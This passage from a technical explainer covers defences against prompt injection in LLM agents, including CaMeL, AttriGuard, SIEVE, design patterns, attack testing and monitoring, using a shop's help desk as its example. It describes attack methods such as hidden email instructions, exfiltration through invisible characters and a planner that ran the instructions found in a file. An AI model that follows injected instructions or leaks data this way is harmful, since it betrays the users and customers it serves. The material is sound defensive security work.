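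A better policy can recover some of the lost tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, both of which kept attack success below 1%. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under a policy that tracked integrity and confidentiality labels through everything the agent did, and 62.5% under one that checked the origin of the data. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, it completed 83.7%. Better documentation also helps, because the planner writes code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that developers therefore have to describe the format that each tool returns first.

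#### Criticism of CaMeL

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks that this separation can't handle because the untrusted text itself specifies the steps. Such tasks are common in a support queue, where a planner told only to handle the next message can't tell whether the message will require a refund, a repair guide or a cancellation.

A planner may also undo the separation to complete a task. One task in the tests by Garby and colleagues was to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program that went through the file and ran the matching tool for each instruction. Two injections succeeded this way with the policies off.

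Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the tags. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition makes the program change it, but not when the condition makes the program leave it unchanged, which also reveals the secret. Their own system is mathematically proven to prevent such leaks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures came from one task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file with a payment request. The false claim about the lamp is a similar problem, because tags show who supplied a statement but not whether it is true.

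Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time as the program runs, so they can't easily express rules about the whole job, such as requiring that every ticket the agent opens eventually be closed. And if the program lacks a required approval, CaMeL may run most of it before it detects the omission. Their extension checks the program before any tool runs and sends violations back to the planner for repair. It simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it can reject some safe programs.

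### Design patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and restricting them so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns, including code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses.

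| Pattern | Restriction | What a hostile email could still do at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the wording of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for its own message |
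| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only as named variables it can't read | Put false or hostile text into a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before outside text arrives | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the customer's words before the model writes its answer | Distort the request extracted from those words |

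Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the patterns with ten worked examples rather than measurements of attacks. In the email example, a fixed plan isn't enough to protect a user who is replying to the attacker. The plan already includes a search and a reply, so a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for something confidential and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

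Their customer service example is a furniture shop's chatbot, and two of its versions could use an encoder. In the first, a topic classifier decides whether a question is about furniture. An attacker can put a furniture question and a forbidden request in the same message, and the classifier can give only one answer for both. In the second, the program uses embeddings to compare the customer's message with a list of approved requests, and carries out the closest match if it is close enough. An attacker can manipulate the match too, but every request on the list is safe to carry out. But an honest question that nobody thought to list gets no answer.

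### Checking what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, lets the agent read everything and then tests whether the outside text caused its next action:

1. The agent reads the email and proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text so that it reads less like an order. It turns structured data into sentences, and "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it.
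3. The agent runs again with the same history of actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the same call appears again, the program carries it out. If the agent no longer calls that tool, the program blocks the call.
5. If the agent calls the tool with different arguments, a language-model judge decides whether the original call fits the user's task.

With the injected email, the second run would receive a description of a notice requesting another customer's address. The agent would then probably not look up that order, and the program would block the lookup if it tried. The false claim would probably still work after the rewriting, because "the customer states that the lamp arrived cracked" remains a reason to pay.

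No fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded against AttriGuard. With the defence on, the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 60% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. A run with Gemini took 32 seconds on average, which is fast enough for email but slow for a chat. The average was 11 seconds without a defence and 165 seconds with CaMeL.

In the adaptive tests described earlier, raising the limit from 200 attempts to 500 produced no more successes against AttriGuard with Gemini. The few successful attacks all got the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there for the visit to look like a sensible part of the user's task.

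These results overstate how well AttriGuard would defend a help desk, because support mail is close to the to-do-list case that it doesn't cover. Before testing, He and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases as out of scope. Liang and colleagues also object to the overhead of running the agent again to check its actions.

Before the agent starts, their alternative, SIEVE, uses a model to work out from the user's request which tool calls to expect and where each argument should come from. For a refund, the amount might have to match the price field of the order record. If the agent's call matches these expectations, SIEVE carries it out without consulting a model again. Otherwise, SIEVE scores the call from 0 to 1, based mainly on a language model's judgement of whether the task needs it. It approves the call at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between.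 A simulated user answered these questions in the tests, so the results don't show how well busy employees would answer them.

### Recipient lists and human approval

A list of permitted recipients is a simple protection against data theft. For a help desk, the list needs only one address per message, the one on file for that customer. For an employee's mailbox, the list could contain people the employee has written to before, and the program could require approval for anyone new. The program shouldn't add everyone who sends the employee mail, because that would include the attacker.

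A general-purpose sandbox doesn't replace a list of allowed recipients. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox allows a program to send mail, an injection can still put private data into an ordinary-looking email. Even if the list contains only internal addresses, an injection can still target the user's coworkers. Beurer-Kellner et al. give the example of an assistant that emails a coworker and asks them to approve something or ignore an alert.

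Human approval works best on a few important actions. Approving 10,000 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take the shop's clerks 83 hours, while approving 200 refunds at one minute each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. The program should therefore remove such characters and display the recipient, the amount and the relevant order fields separately from the customer's text. It should take these details from the tool call that is about to run, not from the agent's summary of it.

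### A test before launch

The test has to show what customers lose on an ordinary day as well as what an attacker gains. The shop could proceed as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 real messages that are newer than any used in training. Remove private details, and have two employees record the right label and action for each.
2. Run every design on the unaltered messages. Count wrong labels, failed tasks and harmless messages that a detector stopped.
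3. Choose 300 varied messages and turn each into an attack. Use direct commands, false notices and false facts, and vary their position in the message.
4. Make adversarial edits to messages that contain no instructions, such as scams, and have an employee confirm that each edited version still means the same.
5. Let an attack program improve the wording against each finished design.
6. Assume that the model has been fooled, and test what the rest of the system still allows.

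The attack search should test the encoder and the language model under the same conditions. If each gets 50 attempts per message, the attacker should see the same kind of output after each attempt, either only the shop's reply or the full probabilities. The language model must also be limited to the encoder's labels. Testing 300 messages with 50 attempts each takes 15,000 model calls, which cost $30 at the earlier assumed price of $0.002 per call.

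The search has to run again after every change to the defence. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran the original attack program against its finished guard, with the same sample budget and three rounds of refinement. Attacks on privacy and data flow succeeded 8.3% of the time, down from 43.3% without the guard. For specification integrity, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%, a weakness that an average over all categories would have hidden.

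The test attacks should include some that change only a tool's arguments, such as the order number in a lookup, and not the choice of tool. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested its own defence by searching through 48 ways of framing each attack. The defence still stopped attacks that hijacked the choice of tool, but it remained weak against mildly worded attacks on the arguments.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) has a good method for the last step. It inserts the malicious tool call directly, instead of trying to persuade the model to make it, and checks whether the surrounding system stops it. The shop can do this in an afternoon for every forbidden action: a refund of $80, a lookup of a stranger's order, and a reply to an unknown address. The shop should also run the calls without defences, because some attacks in *Bounded Agents* failed even then. The agent hadn't yet read the data that the inserted call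 was supposed to steal.

#### Counting damage

A count of wrong labels can favour the more dangerous design. Suppose the shop attacks two designs with the same 300 emails and gets these invented results:

| | Label-only design | One agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 | 3 |
| Clerks' time lost | 90 minutes | none |
| Money wrongly paid | $0 | $100 |
| Other customers' records disclosed | 0 | 1 |

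The label-only design failed 15 times as often, but most shops would rather spend an hour and a half sorting than have a data breach. The table should also include the staff time needed for honest mail, which is high for the label-only design. The shop should decide before the test which results would prevent a launch, such as any disclosure of another customer's record.

#### What no successes in 300 trials means

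If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system gets through 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass such a test about once in 20 attempts. If ten attacks arrive every day, a 1% failure rate means about three successful attacks a month.

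| Independent trials without a success | Highest compatible rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trials must be independent. Three hundred variations on one template may all fail for the same reason, and repeating an attack on the same message adds little. Garby and colleagues ran 47 combinations of task and attack three times each. They note that even if every attack fails in all 141 runs, this shows only that the resistance rate is at least 92.4%, because they count the 47 combinations, not the runs, as trials. The formula also covers only attacks like those in the test, so it gives no bound on how often a more skilful attacker could succeed.

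Comparing two models takes a large sample. If attacks change the label on 5% of 300 messages for one model and 10% for the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 percentage points. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate in 80% of tests takes about 435 attacked messages per model. On the 1,000 honest messages, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, or about 140 messages a day at the shop's volume.

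### Signs of failure in use

Once the system is running, the shop should record each message's label, tool calls and their arguments, and compare these records with earlier weeks. If cancellations usually number between 700 and 900 a day and suddenly reach 1,100, somebody should read a sample of the messages. A repeated phrase may point to an attack, since complaints about a faulty product would vary. The same check is useful before retraining, because repeated phrases can also be a sign of poisoned training data.

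Some signs concern single actions and deserve an immediate alarm:

- a reply to an address that isn't on the customer's account
- a lookup of an order that belongs to someone else, even if the program blocked it
- an outgoing message with a link to a new domain
- several refunds just below $50 to new accounts or to the same bank details
- many slightly different messages from one sender within a few hours

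The shop can also add an invented customer to its records, with an address that no legitimate reply would contain. If that address appears in outgoing mail, data is leaking. This check can catch a single successful theft, which wouldn't visibly change the daily label counts.

The shop also needs to monitor the clerks who approve refunds. If they approve nearly every request within two seconds, they have stopped reading the requests. The shop can mix in a few harmless test requests that the clerks should reject and count how many they catch.

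An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it, so the shop needs a switch that removes the agent's tools while the encoder keeps sorting mail into queues for clerks. Staff should practise using the switch before they need it.
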